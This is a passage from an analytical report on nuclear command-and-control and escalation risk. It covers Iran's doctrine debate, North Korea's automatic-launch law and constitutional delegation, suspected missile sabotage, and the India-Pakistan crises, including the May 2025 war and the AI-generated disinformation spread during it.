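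Iranians use "nuclear doctrine" to mean, for now, their policy on whether to build nuclear weapons at all. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* quotes Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader and a former defence minister, as saying on television in October 2025 that with hindsight he would have supported building a bomb in the 1990s. Hardliners have pressed for a change in doctrine since the wars. On 21 November 2026 the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the doctrine had not changed and that Russia and China opposed changing it, according to Naharnet's *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine* (2026). Two weeks later he hinted at a possible shift, according to Ghanem's *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (2026).

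If Iran did build weapons in these circumstances, its leaders would have unusually strong reasons to expect an attack on their command system. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant. Lindsay finds it reassuring that Stuxnet took years to prepare, since the command system of a working arsenal should be an even harder target. But Stuxnet began as reconnaissance and only later interfered with the machinery. An Iranian official who found foreign software in a nuclear network could cite that history against any colleague who called it mere espionage. In the formula, Iran's leaders would therefore start with a higher estimate of c than a government that had never suffered such an attack.

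They would also have lived through a decapitation strike. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that the opening attacks of 2026 killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and many senior officials and commanders. His son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, has not appeared in any verified photograph or recording since, according to *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* (Isfahani, 2026), an opinion article hostile to the government. In December Araghchi said he had still not met the new leader, according to ABC News' *Iran says war with US remains volatile* (2026).

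A government in this position would find assertive command very hard to sustain. If only the supreme leader could release the weapons, an enemy could block their use by killing or isolating him. If Iran delegated authority to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which controls its missiles, local commanders might act on their own reading of events. Something like this may already have happened with conventional weapons. On 20 March 2026 Iran fired two ballistic missiles towards the US-British base at Diego Garcia, about 4,000 km away and twice the range limit that the elder Khamenei had set. Isfahani interprets the launch as the work of commanders acting for an absent leader, though Tehran denied the launch took place. Araghchi, while defending Iran's claim that it aims only at US bases and not at its neighbours, conceded that "sometimes maybe one rocket goes out of hand".

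Waltz argued in *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb* (2012) that an Iranian arsenal would balance Israel's and make both governments more careful. That outcome depends on both sides knowing that the weapons exist and could survive an attack. A state that arms during a war has a strong reason to keep its first weapons secret until it has enough of them to survive further bombing. Until then, it would have a nuclear threshold that nobody else knew about. US or Israeli officers who bombed a Revolutionary Guard communications bunker during that time would consider it a conventional target because, as far as they knew, Iran had no nuclear weapons to command.

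## North Korea: automatic launch if nuclear command is attacked

North Korea has published much of its threshold for using nuclear weapons, whereas an Iranian arsenal built in wartime would probably have a secret one. On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, passed a law on when the country may use nuclear weapons, who decides, and what should happen if an enemy attacks the command system. Three years earlier, Cheon (2019), in *DPRK's NC3 System*, had found no official description of how North Korea would command its nuclear forces. The previous nuclear law, from 2013, did little more than leave the final order to the army's supreme commander, Kim Jong Un.

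### The 2022 law

CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, lists five situations in which the law permits nuclear use:

1. An enemy has attacked with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or is about to.
2. An enemy has attacked the leadership or the nuclear command body, by nuclear or non-nuclear means, or is about to.
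3. An enemy has launched a deadly military attack on important strategic targets, or is about to.
4. Military operations make nuclear use unavoidable, to stop a war from spreading or to seize the initiative in it.
5. A catastrophic crisis threatens the state's existence and the people's safety.

The much narrower 2013 law reserved nuclear weapons for deterring and responding to an attack by a nuclear-armed state, and exempted non-nuclear states unless they joined such an attack. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, points out that the 2022 law allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons first, even against a state that has none. The fourth condition could apply to almost any war that North Korea was losing. Its conventional forces are far weaker than those of South Korea and the United States, so the law's list of conditions resembles the posture Narang called asymmetric escalation.

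Article 3 of the law gives Kim, as president of the State Affairs Commission, the country's top policy-making body, "monolithic command" and "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. He appoints the members of a command organisation that assists him. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary by the South Korean defence analyst Lee Sangkyu, notes that Kim now holds this authority as head of state rather than head of the army, and infers that political considerations will count for more in nuclear decisions. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, an analysis on a website devoted to North Korea, suggests that the change may instead reflect Kim's relations with his generals.

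The article's last clause covers cases where Kim may be unable to command. If an attack by hostile forces places the command system "in danger", then "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. The targets include the place the attack came from and the enemy's command. The clause is one answer to the always/never problem, because Kim keeps sole control while he is alive and in contact, and an enemy considering killing him has to take into account the risk of a nuclear strike afterwards.

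### What counts as an attack on nuclear command

The law does not mention cyber operations or define "attack" or "in danger". The five conditions describe when Kim *may* use nuclear weapons, but under the last clause of Article 3 a strike *shall* follow. That clause does not require the attack to have destroyed anything. Foreign software that could cut the launch link, but has not yet done so, arguably already puts the command system in danger.

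The danger must come from an attack, however, and cyber espionage is not an attack in the usual sense. A technician who has just found unfamiliar software in a command network usually can't tell whether it is meant for spying or for an attack. The third condition refers to a "military" attack on strategic targets. The leadership condition and the automatic-strike clause omit the word "military", and the leadership condition expressly includes non-nuclear means. On the wording alone, a cyber operation that disrupted nuclear command would probably count as an attack. The absence of one adjective in an awkward official translation is weak evidence, though.

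It is also unclear what the command system includes, such as whether telephone exchanges or power lines that the nuclear forces may share with the rest of the army are part of it. The clause does not specify who judges whether the system is in danger. If Kim does, the clause adds little to the powers he already has, but if somebody else does, his control is less than monolithic.

North Korean officials have applied the law loosely in public. In July 2023, after a US submarine able to carry nuclear missiles had docked in South Korea, the defence minister warned that such visits might meet the law's conditions for nuclear use. The submarine left and North Korea did not attack. This suggests that the threshold for nuclear use is much higher in practice than in official statements, at least in peacetime, but it is weak evidence of how officers would interpret the law's wording during a war.

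### Article 89 and delegation

North Korea's automatic launch clause is in Article 3 of its nuclear forces law, and in October 2022 Davenport had already described it as new. In May 2026 several news outlets reported that North Korea had just adopted an automatic nuclear strike in case an enemy killed Kim. They had confused the clause with a constitutional revision that Seoul had just made public. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* quoted the clause from a "revised Article 3", and UNITED24 Media, citing *The Telegraph*, placed it in the constitution.

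The confusion led to a false explanation in bne IntelliNews's *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike*, which presented the automatic-strike clause as a reaction to the Trump administration's removal of foreign leaders, beginning with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The clause was already more than three years old by then. Kim may well have drawn lessons from Maduro's capture and from the killing of Iran's supreme leader the following month.

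North Korea's parliament amended the constitution in March 2026, and South Korea's government released the text in early May. Among the changes, Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and allows him to delegate authority to use them to the state nuclear command organisation. In November North Korea itself posted the constitution online, and Reddy (2026) reported in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* that it confirmed the earlier accounts. Sputnik's *朝鲜首次公布新宪法，承认存在朝韩两个国家* (2026), based on the posted text, also describes the delegation as optional.

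The 2022 analysis in 38 North helps to show what is at stake. It describes five ways in which Kim could arrange for a launch that he might not be there to order:

| Arrangement | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Units carry out a plan that Kim approved beforehand | Kim becomes the obvious target, and nobody can adapt the plan |
| Succession | A named deputy takes over | The deputy may become a rival, or may prefer to survive and not retaliate |
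| Delegation of details | Kim orders a launch and officers decide how to carry it out | Kim may give the order too early, or die before giving it |
| Delegation in advance | Officers may launch if they lose contact with Kim | Officers with a poor view of events may launch by mistake |
| Hybrid | Front-line units have advance authority, while long-range missiles wait for Kim | The units closest to the fighting have the most freedom |

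According to that analysis, the 2022 law is closest to the automatic arrangement, though people would still be involved in carrying it out, and nothing in the law suggests that launch authority would pass to a successor. Lee also thought that reading delegation into the law would go too far, and compared the clause to Perimeter, a Soviet-built system that can send launch orders to surviving missiles if an attack disables the Russian leadership.

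Analysts disagree about what Article 89 changes. 38 North's *Quick Take* (May 2026) treats it as existing practice, saying that North Korea has had plans for devolved launch authority for years and is now publicising them in its constitution. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) instead treats the article as a move towards delegation. It points out that North Korea had never before mentioned delegating nuclear authority, and suggests that the aim is both to make a strike on Kim less useful to an enemy and to keep dispersed missile units effective after they lose contact with central command.

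The Institute for the Study of War has the better case on the legal text. *Quick Take* traces devolved authority to the 2022 law, but two close readings at the time did not find it there. *Quick Take* may still be right about practice, since a ruler who fears assassination has probably made some such arrangement, whatever the published law contains. Article 89 lets Kim hand authority to one central body that he appoints himself, which is not a decentralised command, and the Institute for the Study of War concedes that nobody knows whether he would do so. If that body is in the same bunker as Kim, delegating authority to it gives very little protection against an attack.

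The two texts are also hard to reconcile. If Kim is dead but the command organisation survives and holds his authority, it could decide to wait, but the automatic-strike clause does not allow a delay. No public document establishes which would prevail.

### Sabotage before launch

North Korea has had specific reasons to suspect foreign interference with its missiles. In *Trump Inherits a Secret Cyberwar Against North Korean Missiles* (2017), David Sanger and William Broad of the *New York Times* wrote that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on the missile programme. Military planners call such operations "left of launch" because they come before the launch on a timeline.

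Sanger and Broad noted that many North Korean missiles had since exploded or veered off course. The Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, had failed in seven of its eight flights (88%), compared with a 13% failure rate for the Soviet missile it was derived from. They did not establish that sabotage had caused the failures, and they concluded that the United States still could not effectively counter the programme.

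The flight record doesn't show whether sabotage caused the Musudan's failures. The chance of seven or more failures in eight flights would be about four in a million if each missile had a 13% chance of failing, but about one in two if each had an 80% chance. There was good reason to think the missile was that unreliable. Its engineers had stretched a submarine missile to make a road-mobile one, and they sometimes tested again within weeks of a failure, which left little time to find the fault. Sceptics of the sabotage theory also pointed out that most of North Korea's launches in those years had succeeded and that the failures clustered in new designs. If there was sabotage, it did not stop the programme. By the end of 2017 North Korea had successfully flown new missiles, including one that could probably reach most of the United States.

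*How to Hack and Not Hack a Missile* (2017), a 38 North article by the aerospace engineer John Schilling, gives technical reasons to doubt that a ballistic missile can be hacked once it reaches the launch site. The missile is not connected to the internet, its guidance computer does one simple job, and it needs no outside instructions in flight. Schilling thought interference was more plausible before the missile reaches the launch site, but it would be slow, uncertain and hard to confirm.

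The American account could affect Kim even if he does not accept it. Sanger and Broad cite reports from 2016 that he had ordered an investigation into whether the United States was sabotaging his launches. If he came to believe this during a crisis, he could not easily check, because a test launch could look like an attack, and a success would show only that one missile worked. Ordinary wear affects missiles one at a time, but a hidden flaw might affect every missile of a type, so having more of that type would not help. If he thought that foreign operators were waiting for the right moment to activate the flaw, he would expect his missiles to become less reliable and would feel pressure to use them before that happened. This use-or-lose pressure can arise even if no one has sabotaged the missiles.

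The United States could do little to relieve Kim's doubt about whether his missiles work. A denial of sabotage would not persuade him, because the United States could issue one whether or not it was true, and a full disclosure would help North Korea repair the damage. Some US officials may want Kim to doubt his missiles, since a leader who isn't sure they work has a reason to avoid war. That doubt is useful as long as Kim thinks he can avoid war, but it becomes dangerous if he believes that an attack on him is coming.

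### Kill Chain and plans to strike the leadership

South Korea gives him grounds for that belief. It has no nuclear weapons and relies, apart from its alliance with the United States, on three conventional programmes. Kill Chain is a plan to find and destroy North Korean missiles that are about to launch. Missile defences would try to intercept any that were still launched. Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, announced in 2016, threatens the leadership in Pyongyang if North Korea uses nuclear weapons. In October 2024 South Korea paraded a missile suited to this task, the Hyunmoo-5, which reportedly carries a conventional warhead of about eight tonnes for use against deep bunkers.

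Lee interprets the automatic-strike clause as a response to the punishment plan. In South Korean doctrine that plan is retaliation, so North Korea can avoid it by not using nuclear weapons. But from inside a bunker, the first missiles of a Kill Chain strike on launchers could be hard to distinguish from those of a strike on Kim, because both would use the same kinds of weapon.

Each Korea therefore plans to strike first if it sees signs that the other is about to. Watanabe (2024), in *North Korea's Doctrine of Nuclear Preemption*, stresses how hard it is to judge that an attack is imminent. Israel managed it in 1967, with good intelligence about the Egyptian air force, but there are few other examples. North Korea's early warning is weak, which is partly why it has tried to put reconnaissance satellites into operation. Until it can watch enemy bases reliably, it has to guess from less direct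 signs whether an attack is coming.

North Korea has more nuclear weapons than the ten assumed for the hypothetical state in the previous section. 38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* gives an estimate of 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026, with material for perhaps 7 to 18 more each year. Donald Trump put the number at 57 in August, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Under the earlier formula's assumptions, a deterrent of that size depends much more on its command links than on how many weapons it has.

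South Korean military intelligence also expects North Korea to deploy new short-range systems along the border. The KN-25 rocket launcher, which North Korea probably tested in August 2026, can carry conventional or nuclear warheads. If South Korean artillery fired back at such a launcher during a border clash, South Korea would believe it was attacking ordinary artillery, but North Korea might see an attack on a nuclear unit.

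*North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* recommends that Seoul turn its three programmes into an AI-driven "kill web". Satellites, drones and software that recognises mobile launchers would share data automatically, so that South Korea could strike a launcher almost as soon as it was found. Better-equipped forces than South Korea's have failed to find mobile launchers in mountainous country. But if the kill web worked, or if Kim thought it did, dispersing his missiles would give him less time. He might then disperse them earlier or give their crews more authority. South Korean officers would also have less time to judge whether a launcher that had left its garrison was preparing to fire or only hiding.

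### A lost connection during a crisis

Suppose that North and South Korean ships have exchanged fire near the disputed sea border and sailors on both sides have died. Kim has moved to a bunker. Mobile launchers have left their garrisons, some with nuclear warheads. On the second night a missile brigade loses its cable link to the nuclear command organisation, and nobody answers on the backup radio. The case is invented, as is the brigade, and there are several ways in which it could have happened:

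- A landslide has broken the cable, or a power cut has shut down a relay station.
- Headquarters has ordered radio silence to hide its position, and the message never reached the brigade.
- A US cyber attack on the air-defence network has spread to an exchange that both networks use.
- Software that a foreign intelligence service installed to listen has crashed the equipment.
- A third state, or a criminal group, has broken something for its own reasons.
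- The United States and South Korea have attacked nuclear command on purpose and are about to strike Kim.

North Korea presumably wrote the law with a deliberate attack in mind, but a brigade commander who loses contact with nuclear command can't tell from the silence alone whether such an attack is the cause.

How he interprets the silence depends on what he expected. Suppose ordinary faults silence the link on one night in a hundred, and an enemy about to strike would silence it nine times out of ten. In peacetime, when he puts the chance of a strike that night at 0.01%, the silence raises it to about 1%. In the crisis, when he puts the chance at 5%, the same silence raises it to about 83%. His estimate also depends heavily on whether he remembers that units in the field lose contact more often than units in garrison. If faults silence a dispersed brigade one night in five, the silence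 raises the crisis estimate to only about 19%.

Under the published law, he would have to decide whether the command system was in danger and whether an enemy attack was the cause. The law sets no standard of proof or waiting period, and it doesn't require him to check by another route. His next step depends on the plan "decided in advance", which is secret. If the plan requires a coded order, he waits. If it requires a launch after a certain number of hours without contact, he may launch because a landslide has cut off communications. Storing warheads separately from launchers would prevent that, but in this case some launchers already have their warheads.

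At the other end of the cable, Kim has lost touch with one brigade and does not know whether he will lose contact with others. He could send a courier and wait until morning, use Article 89 to pass authority to the command organisation while he can still reach it, or order the remaining brigades to prepare for launch in case this is his last chance to do so.

South Korean and US analysts, who cannot see the broken cable, observe launchers preparing to fire and a sudden rise in messages from Kim's headquarters. Kill Chain is designed to detect these signs. If the analysts conclude that a launch is imminent and their side strikes first, the attack will put North Korea's command system in danger. North Korea's mistaken belief that the law's condition had been met will then have helped to cause an attack that meets it. A telephone call might interrupt the sequence, but North Korea stopped answering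 the regular hotlines with the South in April 2023.

The type of escalation also depends on the cause. A launch caused by the landslide would be accidental, while one caused by the cyber attack on air defences would be inadvertent. An agreement to keep cyber operations away from NC3 might have stopped the listening software, but it would not have stopped the landslide. It might not have stopped the attack on air defences if the attackers did not know about the shared exchange.

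### A signal or an operating rule

There are good reasons to suspect that the automatic strike is only a threat aimed at foreign governments and that no brigade has orders to carry it out. An automatic response deters only enemies who know about it, so North Korea had every reason to publish one whether or not it existed. Davenport calls the legislature that passed the law largely symbolic and doubts that the text would constrain the leadership if circumstances changed. Watanabe considers the wider doctrine of pre-emption mainly coercive, a way for a state with weak conventional forces to make its threats of war believable. Lee expects North Korea to try to build something like Perimeter, but only in the long term.

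Kim also has a personal interest in keeping control of launch decisions. He has replaced senior officers far more often than his father or grandfather did, which suggests that he does not trust them much. He therefore seems unlikely to let a brigade commander start a nuclear war just because communications have failed, although he might well prefer foreigners to believe that commanders have this authority.

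Still, North Korea's forces have repeatedly rehearsed nuclear strikes on airfields, ports and command posts in South Korea. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* treats these exercises as evidence of growing skill in passing and authenticating nuclear orders. Although the exercises do not show that anyone has rehearsed a launch without Kim, they show that the units that would carry out a plan decided in advance exist and have practised. Officers in those units can also read the law, and may take the automatic-launch clause seriously if they have never been told it is a bluff.

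The danger would remain even if the threat of automatic launch were a bluff, because the decision would then fall to Kim. The 2022 analysis in 38 North argues that if enemies doubt that the automatic strike would work in wartime, it will not deter them from trying to kill him. Kim would know that he had no reliable arrangement for retaliation after his death. He would therefore have to order any nuclear strike while he was still alive and in contact with his forces, and he would have reason to order it sooner if his communications network were failing.

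## India and Pakistan: crises between two young arsenals

India and Pakistan have fought each other repeatedly since their nuclear tests of May 1998, most recently over four days in May 2025. In that war, Indian missiles hit an air base a few kilometres from the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear forces. The two arsenals were about equal by then. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, cites SIPRI estimates of 172 Indian and 170 Pakistani warheads.

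### No first use and full-spectrum deterrence

India's doctrine is a one-page statement that the Prime Minister's Office (2003) issued on 4 January 2003. India promises to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack "on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere", and says its retaliation will be "massive". The one exception is that India may also use them after a major biological or chemical attack. Only a council chaired by the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The government has approved "alternate chains of command" for retaliation but has not described them.

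A 1999 draft contained neither the exception nor the promise of massive retaliation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016). In August 2019 India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that the country had kept to no first use so far and that its future policy would depend on circumstances. Pakistani officials had never much trusted the pledge.

Pakistan has not published a full doctrine, and it rejects no first use. The best-known account of its threshold comes from Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, the first head of the Strategic Plans Division, which runs the nuclear forces from day to day. During a military standoff with India in 2001–02, he told two visiting Italian physicists, Paolo Cotta-Ramusino and Maurizio Martellini, that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India did any of four things:

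- conquered a large part of Pakistan's territory;
- destroyed a large part of its land or air forces;
- strangled its economy, for example by a naval blockade or by stopping the waters of the Indus;
- destabilised it politically or stirred up large-scale internal subversion.

Kidwai did not define "large". Indian army planners then looked for a way to win a war without crossing those limits. Their idea, known as Cold Start, was to send several armoured groups a short way into Pakistan within days, before its army had fully mobilised or foreign governments could intervene. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a battlefield missile with a range of about 60 km. It has since described its policy as full-spectrum deterrence, meaning it has a nuclear weapon for every level of war, down to a limited armoured attack. The Friday Times' *Can Full Spectrum Deterrence Keep Up The Strategic Equilibrium In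 South Asia?* (2026) links the policy to the stability-instability paradox, the theory that when two states can both survive a nuclear strike and retaliate, a major nuclear war becomes less likely but a limited conventional one more likely.

If Pakistan fired even one nuclear-armed Nasr missile at Indian tanks inside Pakistan, India's doctrine would call for massive retaliation, because its pledge covers Indian forces anywhere. An Indian prime minister might well hesitate to destroy Pakistani cities in response to an attack on a tank column, and Pakistani planners may be counting on that.

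Neither India's statement nor Kidwai's list mentions cyber attacks or AI. As worded, India's pledge rules out a nuclear response to a cyber attack, even one that disabled its nuclear command. But Wan, Kastelic and Krabill (2021) reason in *The Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, that a nuclear state would probably draw the line first at cyber operations that threaten its ability to retaliate. A crippling attack on India's nuclear command would threaten that ability, making the pledge harder to keep.

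Pakistan's last two thresholds are loose enough to include a cyber attack that shut down the banks, or a flood of AI-generated video that set off riots. Kidwai almost certainly did not have either in mind in 2002. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026), a SIPRI paper, makes the broader point that if a state promises to counter the full spectrum of threats, its policy becomes more ambiguous as the kinds of threat multiply, even if no one rewrites it.

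### Kargil, Balakot and a stray missile

Within a year of their nuclear tests, India and Pakistan were at war. In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers, some of them posing as Kashmiri militants, crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied heights above an important Indian road near Kargil. Their commanders apparently assumed that India would not risk a larger war now that Pakistan had nuclear weapons. India fought to retake the heights with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but its government forbade its pilots to cross the line. Pakistan withdrew after its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, met President Clinton in Washington on 4 July.

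Bruce Riedel, a Clinton aide who attended the meeting, later wrote that US intelligence had seen signs that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear missiles, and that Sharif seemed taken aback when Clinton raised it. Pakistani officers have denied any such preparation. If Riedel is right, the prime minister may not have known what his country's nuclear force was doing.

Twenty years later India did cross the line. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, and a Pakistan-based militant group claimed the attack. On 26 February Indian aircraft bombed what India called a training camp near Balakot, the first Indian air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory since 1971. Satellite images suggested that the bombs had missed. Pakistan convened its National Command Authority, the body that decides on nuclear use. On 27 February Pakistani aircraft bombed open ground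 near Indian military sites and shot down an Indian fighter, and Pakistan captured the pilot. India reportedly threatened missile strikes, and Pakistan promised to retaliate if India carried them out. Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March.

Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, wrote in a memoir that an Indian minister called him that week, convinced that Pakistan was preparing to use nuclear weapons. He wrote that US diplomats spent the night persuading each side that the other was not preparing a nuclear attack. No Indian official has confirmed this, and memoir writers have reason to exaggerate their role. India had learned that it could bomb Pakistan proper, and Pakistan had learned that it could retaliate with conventional weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Dynamics* notes that the two countries have drawn different conclusions from their crises.

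On 9 March 2022, an Indian crew accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile during an inspection. The missile carried no live warhead, flew about 124 km into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu without killing anyone. Pakistan's air force tracked it and did not retaliate. India said nothing publicly for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction, and later dismissed three officers for breaking procedure.

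A 2005 agreement requires the two countries to warn each other of ballistic missile tests, but it does not cover cruise missiles, and no test was planned. Politics was unusually calm that week, so Pakistani officers had little reason to think that a single missile heading for a small town was the start of a war, though they would have had more in May 2025.

### The war of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers of the Indus basin between the two countries. Pakistan said it would treat any attempt to stop its water as an act of war. Stopping the Indus had been one of Kidwai's examples in 2002, though India did not yet have the dams to do it.

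On the night of 6–7 May, India launched Operation Sindoor, firing missiles and guided bombs at nine sites that it called militant camps, some deep in Pakistan's Punjab province. India told Pakistan that it had avoided military targets. Pakistan said the strikes had killed civilians, and its fighters shot down several Indian aircraft. The number is disputed. Pakistan claimed five and later six, while India admitted losses without giving a figure.

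Captain Shiv Kumar, an Indian naval attaché, later told a seminar in Indonesia that India had lost aircraft because its political leaders had forbidden attacks on military bases and air defences. He said that after the losses, Indian forces attacked air defences first. The Indian embassy said the press had quoted him out of context. If his account is right, the war resembled the invented radar case at the start of this report quite closely, since an air force that was losing aircraft attacked the radars.

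On 8 and 9 May each side sent drones against the other. India used some of its drones against radars, including one at Lahore. Early on 10 May Indian missiles hit several air bases, among them Nur Khan in Rawalpindi. Pakistan fired Fatah missiles and drones at Indian bases and air-defence sites in an operation it named Bunyanum Marsoos, and India struck more bases that morning. India says it hit eleven bases. Commercial satellite images confirm damage at six or more of them, including cratered runways, and show much less damage on the Indian side.

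Nur Khan houses transport and refuelling aircraft and is in the same garrison district as the Strategic Plans Division, Pakistan's nuclear headquarters. India had conventional reasons to attack the base, and no evidence has emerged that the headquarters was the target. Pakistani officers could not have known that as the missiles came in. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in July 2025 that they had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the BrahMos approaching Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. This is a politician's claim, but the figure is plausible because a BrahMos covers nearly a kilometre a second and ground radar detects a low-flying missile only over the last few tens of kilometres.

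Later that morning Pakistan's military told reporters that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. Within hours the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said on television that no meeting had taken place and none was planned. The announcement may have been a signal to Washington, or the government may have called the meeting in earnest and then cancelled it. Neither India nor Pakistan has reported moving any nuclear weapons.

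### The strike on Kirana Hills

India also hit the Mushaf base at Sargodha, near Kirana Hills, where Pakistan tested bomb components in the 1980s and where analysts suspect it stores weapons. Khan (2026), in *Why Kirana Hills Matters*, says the site is so sensitive because of this history and its location. After the war, social media users spread a rumour that India had bombed the hills and released radiation. The IAEA said there had been no leak. An Indian air marshal denied that India had hit the hills and thanked a journalist for telling him that they had a nuclear installation.

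In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior officer during the war, gave a different account. According to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026), he said India had sent a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it, to hunt for radars near Sargodha. He said it found none and may have come down on the hills. The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak's Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026) presents the hit as certain, but *Kirana Hills Strike* (Sharma, 2026) also reports Chauhan as saying only that it may have happened.

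Both kinds of escalation in this report could have started there. A nuclear crisis would have been accidental if it had begun with the stray drone, and inadvertent if the drone had hit the radar it was looking for and that radar had also guarded a weapons store. The drone searched without a pilot aboard, and its designers had built it to come down somewhere if it found no radar. Planners who send such weapons to look for radars near a nuclear site therefore accept some risk of hitting the site.

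Pakistan's restraint probably mattered too. Daily Pakistan's *India denied knowing about Pakistan's Nuclear Facility at Kirana Hills* (2026) observes that Pakistan stayed quiet about the hills for more than a year. If Pakistan had announced that a nuclear site had been attacked, it would have found it hard not to respond.

### Cyber claims and false videos

Both sides also made claims about cyber attacks, most of which were exaggerated or impossible to check. On 10 May Pakistani media, citing security sources, said that a cyber attack had disabled about 70% of India's electricity grid. India's government called this false, and hundreds of millions of people would have noticed a blackout on that scale. Police in the Indian state of Maharashtra counted about 1.5 million attempted cyber attacks after Pahalgam and said that only about 150 had succeeded. Indian hacking groups, whose ties to the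 government are unclear, claimed to have broken into Pakistani databases. There is no public evidence that either country's hackers reached the other's nuclear command.

Even so, the claim about the grid could have been dangerous if Indian officers had been dealing with an ordinary power cut at a command post that day. Pakistan would have appeared to admit causing an outage that it had not caused.

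False videos had a wider reach than the hacking. In one AI-made clip, Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. Hundreds of thousands of people watched it on X, and several Indian news outlets reported it as real. According to Wan, mainstream broadcasters in both countries carried AI-generated material about successful strikes on strategic targets and captured territory. Other falsehoods spread without AI. Indian channels used old footage and rumour to report that Karachi's port had been destroyed, and Pakistani accounts shared clips from a video game. Chauhan said the armed forces spent about 15% of their time during the operation countering false stories.

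Wan thinks the disinformation could easily have turned the crisis into a longer war, with a direct nuclear confrontation possible. There is little evidence for this. No one has shown that a commander on either side acted on a false video, and both militaries could consult their own radars and pilots. Disinformation is more likely to prolong a conflict by turning the public against a ceasefire. Ministers know that viewers who believe their navy has just destroyed the enemy's main port will see a ceasefire the next day as a betrayal.

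A fake about the nuclear forces themselves could also do harm. Pakistan's real nuclear signal on 10 May was an announcement that a minister contradicted within hours. An AI-made video of a general announcing a nuclear alert, followed by an official denial, would have looked much the same to Indian officials.

### Control or luck

Many officers on both sides see the war as proof that they can control escalation. India first struck militant sites and told Pakistan that these were its targets. Both air forces fired from their own side of the border and used only conventional weapons. On the afternoon of 10 May, Pakistan's director general of military operations called his Indian counterpart on the military hotline, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time. Chauhan said three weeks later that there was a lot of space before the nuclear threshold and that nothing had come near it.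 General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then chairman of Pakistan's joint chiefs, agreed that nothing nuclear had happened but warned of miscalculation in the next crisis.

The other reading is that outsiders and luck stopped a war that neither side knew how to end. The US vice president, JD Vance, called India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, on 9 May, and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to Pakistan's army chief the next day. President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did. India insists that the ceasefire was bilateral and that Pakistan requested it. Munir Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador to the UN, writes in Geo News' *War is not an option* (2026) that India urgently sought American intervention. How much the calls mattered depends on what the two governments would have done without them, and both have reasons to misreport that.

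The two sides' accounts of their own plans support the second reading. Akram describes Pakistan's rule as "quid pro quo plus", under which it answers each Indian attack one step higher. Chauhan said that a key principle of India's plan was to deliver the final strike, and that Sargodha remained cleared for further attack even after Pakistan had made contact about talks. The two states cannot both strike last, so if each follows its rule, the exchange has no natural end below the nuclear threshold. To end it, one of them must break its rule or accept an outside proposal that lets both claim to have won.

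The long record of crises that ended without nuclear use is weaker evidence of control than it seems. APLN (2026) examines nuclear signalling in six India-Pakistan crises and concludes that nuclear deterrence can help contain the violence, but that mistakes, passion and faulty technology always leave some risk. Even if each of six crises had carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear use, which is a very high risk, the chance of getting through all six without it would have been 0.9^6, or about 53%.

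India's military action against Pakistan has also gone further over successive crises. In 1999 India's pilots did not cross the Line of Control, in 2019 they bombed a hillside beyond it, and in 2025 India hit air bases across Pakistan. The two governments have learned from each crisis only that the force used was below the nuclear threshold, and they still do not know where that threshold is.

### New commands and the clashes of 2026

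Both countries have since changed their forces. In August 2025 Pakistan announced a separate army rocket force for conventional missiles, and in November a constitutional amendment made the army chief, Asim Munir, chief of defence forces as well. The amendment also created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on Munir's recommendation. Akram says the new force's Fatah missiles can reach all of India's military facilities, and that Pakistan has "visibly separated" its nuclear command from them.

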